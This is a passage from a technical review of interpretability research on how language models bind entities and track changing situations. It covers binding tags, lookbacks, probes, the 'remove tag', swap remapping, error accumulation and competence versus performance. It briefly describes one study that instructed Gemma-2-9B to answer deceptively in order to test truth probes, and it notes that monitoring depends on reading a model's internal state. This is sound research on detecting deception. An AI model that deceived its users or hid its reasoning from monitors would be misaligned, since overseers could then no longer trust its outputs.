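| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Countries, with a random vector instead | 98% | 100% |
| People, with a random vector instead | 98% | 100% |

The row for swapping both is especially convincing because the correct answers came back. If each swap had simply damaged the model, doing both should have made its answers worse. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

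The tags also partly transfer between tasks. With three people and three countries, removing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (one in three). Tags from the same task brought accuracy back to 88%. Tags from a task about coloured shapes brought it to 71%, and tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions brought it to only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they also found a question-answering task for which models bind information in another way.

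### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models use such tags to find an answer. They call the process a *lookback*. It works like collecting a coat from a cloakroom, where you match the number on your ticket to the number on a hanger and take the coat hanging there. The ticket is the *pointer*, which the model holds at a later token. The number on the hanger is the *address*, held at an earlier token, and the coat is the *payload*, the information stored with the address. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token.

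Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. In a simplified version, the texts look like this:

| | Original story | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
| Second sentence | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | tea |

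Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the source into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had already retrieved the drink by then. But when they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer".

The model had not given that answer for either text. The answer makes sense if the activations at those layers contain a pointer meaning "the first drink in the story", which leads to tea in the source and beer in the original story. It is hard to think of another explanation for this error.

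An earlier lookback determines which drink to point to. At the word for each drink, the model stores the order in which the drink, its owner and its container appeared. The names in the question supply the matching pointers. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the stored order information between the two drinks, the model answered with the other drink. The effect was clearest between layers 33 and 38. They also report results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

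In these stories, each person fills one container, and nobody changes its contents afterwards. The experiments therefore explain how a model retrieves a fact from the text, but not how it handles a later change to that fact. They also included only questions that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes.

### Several binding mechanisms at once

A pointer to "the first drink" works well in a story with two drinks. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on as many as twenty pairs. All nine models did two tasks, one of them about boxes, and two of the models did ten tasks.

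To separate the possible mechanisms, they chose pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Here is a short example:

> Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

> Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the final token's activations from the source into the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer.

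| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

A model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves pie?" The activations at "Ann" can't contain anything about "pie", which comes later, so the model can't find Ann by searching for a name stored with "pie".

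Copying the answer itself would also have produced "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source whose answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the original text. The patched model did not answer "cod", although it did when they patched the next layer. The activations at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer to the answer, and the original text had nothing for it to point to.

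With twenty groups of entities, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped it pick out the right group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group i a score:

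score(i) = positional term, highest at i_P and falling off on both sides + lexical bonus if i = i_L + reflexive bonus if i = i_R

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve, wider in the middle of the list. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula matched Gemma's answer probabilities with an average score of 0.95. A purely positional account scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. That comparison is a little unfair, because the positional account had to put all its probability on one group. With the bell curve, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the model was asked for.

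The balance also shifted when the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler into the box task. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism became less precise for groups in the first half. A mechanism found in a text with two boxes may therefore explain much less of the model's behavior with twenty boxes in a long document.

### How an intervention can mislead

Patching a subspace can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 when Box A contains the key and −1 when it contains the ring, but later layers don't use it. The second, a *dormant pathway*, is always 0 in ordinary texts, but if it became negative, later layers would produce the answer "the ring".

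| Activation | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the key | 1 | 0 | the key |
| Text with the ring, both numbers copied | −1 | 0 | the key |
| Text with the ring, only the diagonal direction copied | 0 | −1 | the ring |

The last two rows show the result of patching the text with the key. The diagonal direction mixes the two numbers equally, so patching along it subtracts 1 from both, which activates the dormant pathway. The model never uses this direction to answer, even though the result makes it look like the place where the model stores the contents of Box A.

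One check is to patch the entire activation as well, which has no effect in this example. Prakash and colleagues got the same change of answer whether they patched the whole residual stream or only the subspace they had identified, so this objection does little to weaken their result. For Othello-GPT, a dormant pathway that produced the right legal moves for thousands of edited boards would have to contain much of the game's logic.

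Researchers can also be misled when they search for a map between a network and a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can be fitted to almost any network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. For the algorithm's state "Box A contains the ring", such a map only has to pick some activation that makes the remaining layers output "the ring", and it can do the same for every other state. Interchange accuracy could then be perfect, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

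A similar remedy to the one for probes is to allow only simple maps and check that the same search fails on an untrained network. Swapping whole activations between texts avoids the problem because it requires no search for a map. The tags in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment are also relatively safe from it because they are just average differences between activations.

Finally, the part of the activations that a probe relies on may not be the part that drives the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for whether a statement is true. They used a tool called a *sparse autoencoder* to split the activations into thousands of features. They then ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly each affected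 the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

They then erased sets of 16 features. Erasing features near the top of both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's own output.

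Part of this result is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected the more effective features partly for their influence on the output. Also, of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the features might simply promote the word "True" rather than represent whether a statement is true. Because the experiment concerned truth, it doesn't show how often probes for an object's location have the same problem. It does show why we can't identify what a model uses from a probe's weights alone.

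### What a sound intervention must show

Suppose researchers claim to have found the directions in which a model stores the key's location. They should choose the directions and layers using one set of puzzles, then change the stored location from Box A to Box C on a new set. The claim predicts a pattern of answers after this change, not just a single answer.

| Test after the change | Predicted result |
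|---|---|
| Where is the key? | Box C |
| What does Box C contain? | its previous contents and the key |
| What does Box A contain? | its previous contents without the key |
| Where is the cup? | no change |
| The same questions after a random change of equal size | no change |

If only the answer to "Where is the key?" changes, the model may use the directions for that question alone. If everything in Box A seems to move to Box C, the researchers probably changed the box's identity, not the key's location. If the random change has a similar effect, they have no evidence that their directions are special.

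The researchers should also try the same directions on reworded puzzles, on puzzles with more boxes, and on stories about people in rooms, because the result may hold only for the puzzles they started with.

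## Whether the state is updated while reading or worked out when asked

An intervention can show that a model uses a stored fact without showing when the model worked it out. The timing matters for the claim that a model keeps a situation up to date as it reads. A text that puts a sentence between the last update and the question makes the difference visible:

> Box A contains the key. Box B contains the coin. Move the key from Box A to Box B. Tom looks out of the window. What does Box B contain?

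A model might update a record of the boxes as it reads, or it might store information from each sentence separately and combine it when the question arrives. These two methods would produce different activations.

| Place in the text | Running record | On-demand computation |
|---|---|---|
| End of the sentence about the move | Box A is empty, Box B contains the key and the coin | the key goes from A to B |
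| Sentence about Tom | the contents of both boxes are still available | nothing new about the boxes |
| "What does Box B contain?" | the model looks up Box B | the model combines the coin and the key, for Box B only |

A left-to-right model processes the sentence about Tom before it reaches the question, so its activations at that point are the same whichever box the question names. A running record therefore has to cover both boxes.

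### Probes on the box puzzles

Tang and colleagues looked for such a record in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the box benchmark so that the object always comes before the box, as in "the apple is in Box 0". By the time a model reaches the last box number in a phrase, it has read everything the phrase says.

They trained three kinds of linear probe, one of each kind for each of the 100 objects. A *global* probe predicts which of the seven boxes contains the object, or that none does. A *local* probe predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the question. A *mention* probe predicts only whether the object occurs in the text. All three read the activations at the word "the" in an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", just before the model names an object.

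For objects that the text mentioned, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). The local probes were right almost 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). The mention probes also did well, so the activations contain some information about objects in other boxes, but that information isn't organized by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

By itself, this result doesn't show what the model had stored before the question. The word "the" comes after the number of the box, when only that box's contents are needed, so a model could have a complete record elsewhere without copying the contents of all seven boxes there. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried earlier tokens, but the full stop after the last instruction gave worse results than "the". They then trained probes on the box numbers within each instruction to see whether a model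 at least works out the new contents of the box that the instruction changes.

For CodeLlama-13B, these probes were 88% accurate, about the same as the local probes at "the". But this figure is inflated, because any given box holds only a minority of the objects. The probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At "the", the corresponding figures were 63% and 57%. The contents of the box seem to become readable only after the question has named the box.

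One weakness of this evidence is that Tang and colleagues trained the probes on the box numbers only for the last layer, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers. Experiments with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, show that a state can appear partway through a computation and then disappear. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), models trained only on the final answer computed each intermediate state exactly at a particular loop, but almost never had the whole sequence of states right at the last loop. The models still used the states while they lasted, since when the experimenters replaced one with a state from another input, the rest of the computation followed the replacement.

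The other weakness is that the models were bad at the puzzles in the format used for the probes, which had no worked examples. CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a box in 5% of cases after one instruction had affected it and 23% after two. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 29% and 56% of cases, but with two worked examples it reached 91% and 74%. A missing global state is less surprising in a model that usually gets the answer wrong, so it would be worth repeating the probes with worked examples. In the study's defence, many of the errors were incomplete lists or failures to say that a box was empty. After a single instruction to put an object into a box, the first object CodeLlama-13B named was right 91% of the time.

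A model that works out the state only when asked could still apply the relevant instructions one at a time, in successive layers. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, someone adds a watch, and someone then removes the peach. If the model applied these steps in order, probes for the original contents should do best in early layers and probes for the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order. Probes for earlier states did best at about the same layers as probes for the final state, but they did less well. We would expect this if the probes for earlier states worked only because those states share objects with the final one. The models seem to gather the relevant instructions all at once.

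### The remove tag

Tang and colleagues found that models handle an instruction to put an object into a box with roughly the same lookup they use for the opening description, with the object tied to the box's number. They confirmed this in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Removal works differently, and a model that gathers instructions in parallel needs some way to leave out an object that has been removed.

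One study compared CodeLlama-13B's answers to puzzles with and without an instruction to remove an object from a box. Adding the instruction made most of the mentioned objects more likely as answers, but it increased the removed object's likelihood much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, though by less, when the instruction was about a different box from the one in the question.

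Probes could detect that an object had been removed from a particular box, both at the object's name in the instruction and at the box number. To find out which the model uses, Tang and colleagues erased the information at each place in turn. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on whether the model listed the object. The model therefore seems to rely on a *remove tag* attached to the object that does not identify the box it left.

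The tag causes no errors in the original benchmark but should cause them on other puzzles, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 puzzles of each of three new kinds. The table gives the share of puzzles on which the object wrongly disappeared, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer brought it back.

| New item | Error, 13B | Error, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
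| The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill; remove the pill from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1; put the peach into Box 0; what is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

An analysis of activations predicted mistakes that nobody had tested for, which is impressive. The two-pill items are the cleanest test, since the instruction is clear and only one pill should go. In the hat items, the instruction is impossible to follow, so a reader might reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong.

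The repair worked less well when someone put the peach back, probably because the model must also know that the peach went into Box 0 *after* it was removed. Erasing the tag doesn't give the model that order. The larger model made this mistake in only about three of 300 items, so it must have some way of taking order into account, or of letting a later mention outweigh the tag. Its repair rate of 50% means little because it is based on so few mistakes.

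These errors are strong evidence for the remove tag, but they don't show that the model works out the state only when asked. A model with a running record would make the same mistakes if it responded to "remove the pill" by deleting every pill from the record. The evidence about timing comes from the probes. One tested for accumulated removals, for example whether the activations at a later instruction still encoded that the apple had left Box 1, and it did barely better than chance.

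### Swaps and the question

A model can handle a removal without knowing where anything is, but to handle a swap it must relate two boxes to each other. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must then say what Box R contains.

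Each box shares a binding identifier with its object, so R and the rabbit have tag 0, S and the sock have tag 1, and T and the toy have tag 2. A model with a running record would change these pairs at the swap. Oh and Demberg propose that the model leaves them alone and applies a remapping when the question arrives. For a swap of the boxes with tags i and j, the remapping is

ρ(k) = j if k = i, ρ(k) = i if k = j, and ρ(k) = k otherwise.

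The question names Box R, which has tag 0. The swap turns 0 into 1, and the object with tag 1 is the sock.

To trace the information, the researchers copied activations between texts that differed in one respect, such as which object was in Box S. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer. If the model had updated its record of the boxes when it read about the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through that updated record. Information about the boxes did pass through the sentence about the swap.

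Oh and Demberg also copied in activations from a text with a different outcome, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop had a weaker effect, and only on the answer about the box in the original question. Copying at the colon shifted the answers about all three boxes, which is unsurprising because the activations there already contain the answer in late layers. The full stop result is evidence against the model keeping a complete record at that token, but the record might be spread over other tokens in the sentence.

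They then searched for the attention heads that perform the task and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The table shows how often the right object scored highest of the three.

| Model | Heads kept | Whole model | Selected heads only | Random heads, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% | 34% |
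| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% | 38% |

A small set of heads is enough for most of the behaviour, and random heads do about as well as guessing. This shows where the computation happens but not when. One group of heads in Gemma-2-9B gives evidence about timing, because these heads select which earlier pair to read and act at the colon, after the question. When Oh and Demberg changed the tag that the heads were looking for, the heads' attention switched to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. When Oh and Demberg also changed the stored tags to match, the figure fell to 12%, as expected if the heads compare the tag they are looking for with the stored tags. The Llama models didn't show this cancellation, so they may implement the lookup differently.

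The study covers only one relevant swap, although Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and an additional distractor swap. Ten swaps of the same boxes would need ten remappings in the right order, and a model's fixed number of layers limits how many it can apply one after another.

### Models that combine the updates

The transformers in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* solve this problem by combining updates in advance. Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order.

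The models learned a version of the halving method. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ are rearrangements, the activations at the fourth token develop like this:

| After | Activations at the fourth token encode |
|---|---|
| reading the token | a₄ |
| one layer | a₃ followed by a₄ |
| two layers | a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ in order |

Seven layers are in principle enough for 100 rearrangements. The results from both probes and interventions fitted this account. With each deeper layer, probes could read the state after exponentially longer sequences, and a longer opening stretch of the sequence had activations that no longer affected the final answer.

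Some models used a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the correct order among those left. These models usually failed on shorter sequences than the others did. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any model applied the rearrangements one by one. A transformer can't do that for long in its activations, because the early layers at one token can't use the result from a late layer at the previous token, so each step would need a later layer than the one before. Their models instead build the state afresh at every token, before anyone asks for it, from overlapping blocks of rearrangements.

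Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the puzzles explains why these models combine updates when the ones they studied apparently don't. Each box instruction names the objects it affects, and those names are also the possible answers, so a model can pick them out without working out any intermediate state. A model can't do this with rearrangements of five objects.

Training is another likely reason. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to predict the state after every rearrangement, so the models needed it at every token. A model trained on ordinary text needs the state only as far as it helps predict the next word. The looped transformers that lost their intermediate states were trained only on final answers.

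But a model doesn't always need to be graded at every step to learn to update the state as it reads. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer to answer one query at the end of a 17-line program. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` and then ask for z. The model got more than 99.9% of new programs right. When Wu and colleagues changed the 8 and copied the resulting activations into the original run, they found that the number often passed from line to line, appearing at the "b" in the second line and then at the "q" in the third.

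Both of those tokens come before the query about z, so the model had started to work out the values of q and z before reading it. The effect was weaker in longer chains, and in chains of four steps it disappeared after the second step. The model also used a cruder rule when the answer was in the first line. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only what it needs to follow the chains, not the complete state of the program.

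All these models are small and specialised, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### Moving a state between two histories

A large language model can update at least some quantities as it reads. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in the current line, which it uses to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. A line break could come after almost any word, so the count is useful throughout the text.

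Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested whether models carry a running count from one item to the next. They gave a model a row of identical items, replaced the activations at the last few items with activations from a row of a different length, then added more items and asked for the total. A model that recounted from the text would give the true total, while one that continued from the transplanted count would give the other row's length plus the number of new items. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the second answer in 10 of 13 cases, and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model did so in 9 of 20.

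They then applied the method to objects that change places, which comes closest to a direct test of the two accounts. Take two texts that differ only in the first swap:

> Text 1: Swap A and B. Swap B and C.

> Text 2: Swap A and C. Swap B and C.

The second sentence is the same in both texts, but the objects end up in different places. Dai and Fan copied that sentence's activations at layer 8 and above from Text 2 into a run on Text 1, and left all other activations before the question unchanged. If these activations record only that B and C changed places, the copy should make no difference. If they also contain the effects of the first swap, the answers should shift toward Text 2.

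The table shows how often the Gemma 4 model gave the answer that was correct for the other text when asked about objects whose final places differed between the two texts. In the control, Dai and Fan wrote the run's own activations back.

| Objects | First swap in the other text | Second sentence copied | Control | All activations copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a different pair | 56% | 16% | 71% |
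| 3 | none | 59% | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | a different pair | 29% | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | none | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | a different pair | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | none | 44% | 32% | 91% |

The copy shifted the answers in every row, by between 8 and 40 percentage points. The control rates are higher where the other text has no first swap, probably because a model that overlooks the first swap in Text 1 gives that text's answer. The model still reported the first swap of Text 1 correctly every time, so the copy hadn't replaced its record of what the text said. An earlier version of the experiment, in which the texts differed in the *last* swap, failed this check because the model also misreported the wording of that swap after the copy.

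This is evidence that activations at a later update carry some of the effects of earlier updates before the question arrives, which counts against the view that the model works out the state entirely when asked. It isn't evidence of a complete running record, because with four or five objects most answers didn't change to match the other text's state. The activations might also carry information about the earlier swap rather than the resulting positions, and the model might combine the two swaps only when asked.

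The same model's errors don't fit either account neatly. With four objects, it correctly placed an object from the last swap in 100% of cases after one swap, 88% after two, 75% after three and 52% after four. For an object that no swap had touched, the figures were 100%, 98%, 31% and 17%. A model that worked backwards from the question should do best on the untouched object, because it is still where it started. One that kept a complete running record should also place it correctly. Perhaps, after several swaps, this model answers as if any object in a question must have moved.

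### Whether on-demand computation maintains a representation

Even if people agree that a model works out the state of a situation only when asked, they can still disagree about whether it maintains a representation of that situation.

One view is that a model that works out the state only when asked doesn't keep a representation of the situation, because such a representation has to change when the situation changes. After reading that a key was moved from Box A to Box B, the model has one trace that links the key to Box A and another that describes the move, but none that represents the key as being in Box B. Similarly, a list of bank transactions isn't a balance, even though anyone can calculate the balance from it. If having the materials for an answer were enough, the printed text would itself represent the current situation, and the claim that a model does so would be trivial.

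The opposite view is that the traces are a store spread over many tokens. They are more than a copy of the text, since the model has added tags that mark which box each object belongs to and which objects have been removed. A transformer can only record a change by adding something at a later token, like a reader of Heim's file who dates new entries instead of deleting old ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition also applies to the activations of all tokens together, so a probe that reads one token can show only that the state is missing from that token.

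Defenders of this view are right that Tang and colleagues' probe results count only against a complete summary at the tokens examined, not against every kind of stored state. But the idea of a distributed store needs a limit, or the printed text itself would count as a store. Requiring a simple map from activations to the state provides that limit, because what matters is how much computation remains when the question is asked.

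By this standard, the answer depends on the kind of update. When each instruction names an object and its new box, a simple lookup finds the object's latest trace, so it seems fair to say that the traces represent where the object is. The remove tag makes this representation defective because it doesn't record which pill was removed. One swap requires only a single remapping, which is still fairly simple. After twenty swaps that build on each other, nearly all the work of finding the current arrangement remains, so it would be misleading to say that the unprocessed traces represent that arrangement.

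The difference also matters for monitoring a model during a long task. If the model keeps a running record, an observer could read what it represents as true directly from that record. If it keeps separate traces, the observer would have to combine them and might do so differently from the model.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better test would use updates that depend on earlier ones, such as swaps or tipping one box into another, followed by a neutral sentence like the one about Tom. The experimenter would let the model read everything normally, then block the question and the answer from attending to anything before the neutral sentence. If the model still answered correctly whichever box the question named, the tokens of the neutral sentence would have to contain information about the contents of every box, and both sides would agree that the model had maintained the state.

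If the model failed, the experimenter could restore access to the last update, then to the one before it, and so on. A model that keeps a running record at each update should need only the last one or two, while one that works out the state only when asked should need every update that affects the box in question.

A third step would test for a distributed store. The experimenter would train a probe that can search all the tokens before the question but look up only one per object, so it could find the latest trace but couldn't follow a chain of swaps. The probe would need the usual controls, especially the same probe on plain word vectors, since the words of the text are also spread over those tokens. If the probe found the current box after ten swaps and the controls didn't, the model must have combined the swaps while reading.

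Whatever the probe found, a transplant like Dai and Fan's would be needed to show that the model uses it. The model should also solve the puzzles reliably, since a negative result could otherwise be due to its mistakes rather than its method.

None of the tracking experiments described here examined the activations of a frontier model. The largest model that Tang and colleagues probed has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and Dai and Fan moved object states in only one model, with two swaps. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns characters in a line of text, not people or objects. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on closed models because they have no access to the activations. More layers would leave room for combining more updates, and training on long programs might reward keeping a running record, but it is unknown whether either has led a model to keep one.

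Written reasoning makes the question harder to study in the strongest models. When Dai and Fan let the Gemma 4 model reason before answering, it went back over the text, applied both swaps in order and answered correctly in 38 of 39 cases where the transplant had previously misled it. A frontier model that does the same could answer correctly whether or not it had kept any record of the state while reading.

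## How to weigh correct tracking against lapses

A model may correctly state where a key is in one puzzle and get it wrong in the next. We can weigh each answer by comparing how probable it would be under each explanation of what the model does.

Suppose there are only two explanations. A *tracker* follows the situation and gets 95% of all items right. A shortcut gets 87% of trivial items right but only 3% of non-trivial ones (rounded figures from Kim and Schuster's reanalysis of the Alchemy probe). Dividing the probability of an answer under one explanation by its probability under the other shows how strongly the answer favours either explanation.

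| Answer | Tracker | Shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, trivial item | 95% | 87% | 1.1 to 1 for the tracker |
| Wrong, trivial item | 5% | 13% | 2.6 to 1 for the shortcut |
| Right, non-trivial item | 95% | 3% | 32 to 1 for the tracker |
| Wrong, non-trivial item | 5% | 97% | 19 to 1 for the shortcut |

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how reliable a real tracker would be. With these figures, one right answer on a non-trivial item is worth about as much as 39 right answers on trivial ones. A lapse on a non-trivial item also carries a lot of weight, since it nearly cancels one right answer, leaving a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

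If the answers are independent, we can multiply the ratios. Eight right answers and two lapses on non-trivial items then favour the tracker over the shortcut by more than two billion to one. This is overwhelming evidence against the shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the model is a tracker. A tracker would make two or more mistakes in ten items only about 9% of the time, so a third explanation might fit better than either.

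### Which items go wrong

One possible explanation for a mix of correct tracking and lapses is a partial mechanism that handles most updates but fails on one kind. The remove tag, a real example, makes a model lose track of an object when someone removes an identical one from another box.

A hypothetical test has 20 non-trivial items, 4 of which involve such a removal. The tracker gets 95% of all items right, while the partial mechanism gets 95% of the other items right but only 5% of these four. Two models each make four mistakes, so both score 80%. The first makes all four on the removal items, and its answers are about 130,000 times (19⁴) more likely under the partial mechanism than under the tracker. The second makes one mistake on a removal item and three elsewhere, and its answers are 361 times (19²) more likely under the tracker.

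Real benchmarks show similar differences. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports an accuracy of 47.3% on the box puzzles and 46.2% on BABILong, which hides the relevant facts in long texts. On the box puzzles, 25.9% of the wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the box, compared with 1.4% on BABILong. An outdated answer suggests that the model missed an update or failed to apply it, so the two scores probably reflect different problems.

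A partial mechanism proposed to explain a model's mistakes has to predict errors on new items, because some description will fit any set of mistakes already seen. Tang and colleagues predicted such errors for the remove tag, which makes their result more convincing than a list of puzzles that a model failed.

### How small errors add up

As with the 1,000 swaps, rare mistakes add up. At 99% per update, a model has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 updates without one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. With a success rate of p per step, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

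H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy per step that hardly shows on short puzzles can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

To test whether errors behave this way, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

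Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell over the conversation. They then rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The models did worse as the history contained more wrong answers. Qwen3 models that could reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

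Ten mistakes in one conversation may be one mistake and its consequences, so we shouldn't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence against tracking. Correct answers can also mislead. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that models sometimes kept an earlier error and sometimes changed a correct state when nothing in the text had changed it. Occasionally, an unprompted change accidentally restored the correct state.

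Errors can also cluster by wording. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), small models converted lines of text into updates, and their mistakes depended heavily on the sentence template. For some kinds of event, errors within a template had a correlation of 0.63 to 1. At a correlation of 0.63, 50 items from one template provide about as much information as 1.6 independent items, by the standard formula for clustered samples. A test with many templates and a few items for each is much more informative.

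Repeating a question doesn't necessarily help. If a model errs 1% of the time and its errors are independent, two attempts will both fail only once in 10,000 cases. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found that some steps had unusually high error rates, so both attempts were more likely to fail on them. Discarding badly formatted responses reduced these double failures.

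The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose a network stores an object's location as 0 for Box A and 1 for Box B, and treats anything above 0.5 as Box B. If every update wrongly adds 0.004 to the stored value, the network will treat an object in Box A as being in Box B after about 125 updates. If the errors are positive or negative at random, they partly cancel, and a typical total doesn't reach 0.5 until about 15,600 updates.

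*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect a transformer's errors to be correlated, since it processes every token with the same attention matrices. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) shows that one common class of recurrent network can't correct errors along the directions that separate states. Such a network can answer correctly for a long time and then fail once the accumulated error becomes too large, so its late failures don't show that it never represented the state.

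In ordinary prose, the formula can underestimate how often a model gets a whole passage right, because most words don't depend on the situation. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a few decisive tokens. If a passage of 1,000 words has ten places where the writer must know where the key is, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all ten right about 90% of the time. Applying the same error rate to all 1,000 words would give a chance of about 0.004%.

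### When a lapse is somebody else's fault

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam through nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers readily apply the second half of this lesson to language models but neglect the first. They describe three kinds of *auxiliary factor* that can hide a competence:

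- **Task demands.** The test also requires some unrelated skill, such as answering in a fixed format.
- **Limits on computation.** The model must answer at once when it needed more steps.
- **Interference.** Another process in the network disturbs the one that would have given the right answer.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives an example of a task demand from grammar. A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but choose the wrong sentence when asked which is better. The paper predicts that such demands hurt weaker models more, just as they do younger children.

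*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in its probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. For tracking, that seems too generous to the model, because a shortcut can also produce the right probabilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy doesn't establish competence unless the experimenter has controlled for shallow rules.

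Without limits, the appeal to competence could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf offer a useful test, which is whether the fault lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies elsewhere, the lapse is little evidence against the competence. The remove tag produces both the right answers in ordinary puzzles and the mistake with the pills, so the mistake counts against the model's representation and not just its performance.

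An excuse should also make predictions that could turn out false.

| Proposed cause | What should restore the right answer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
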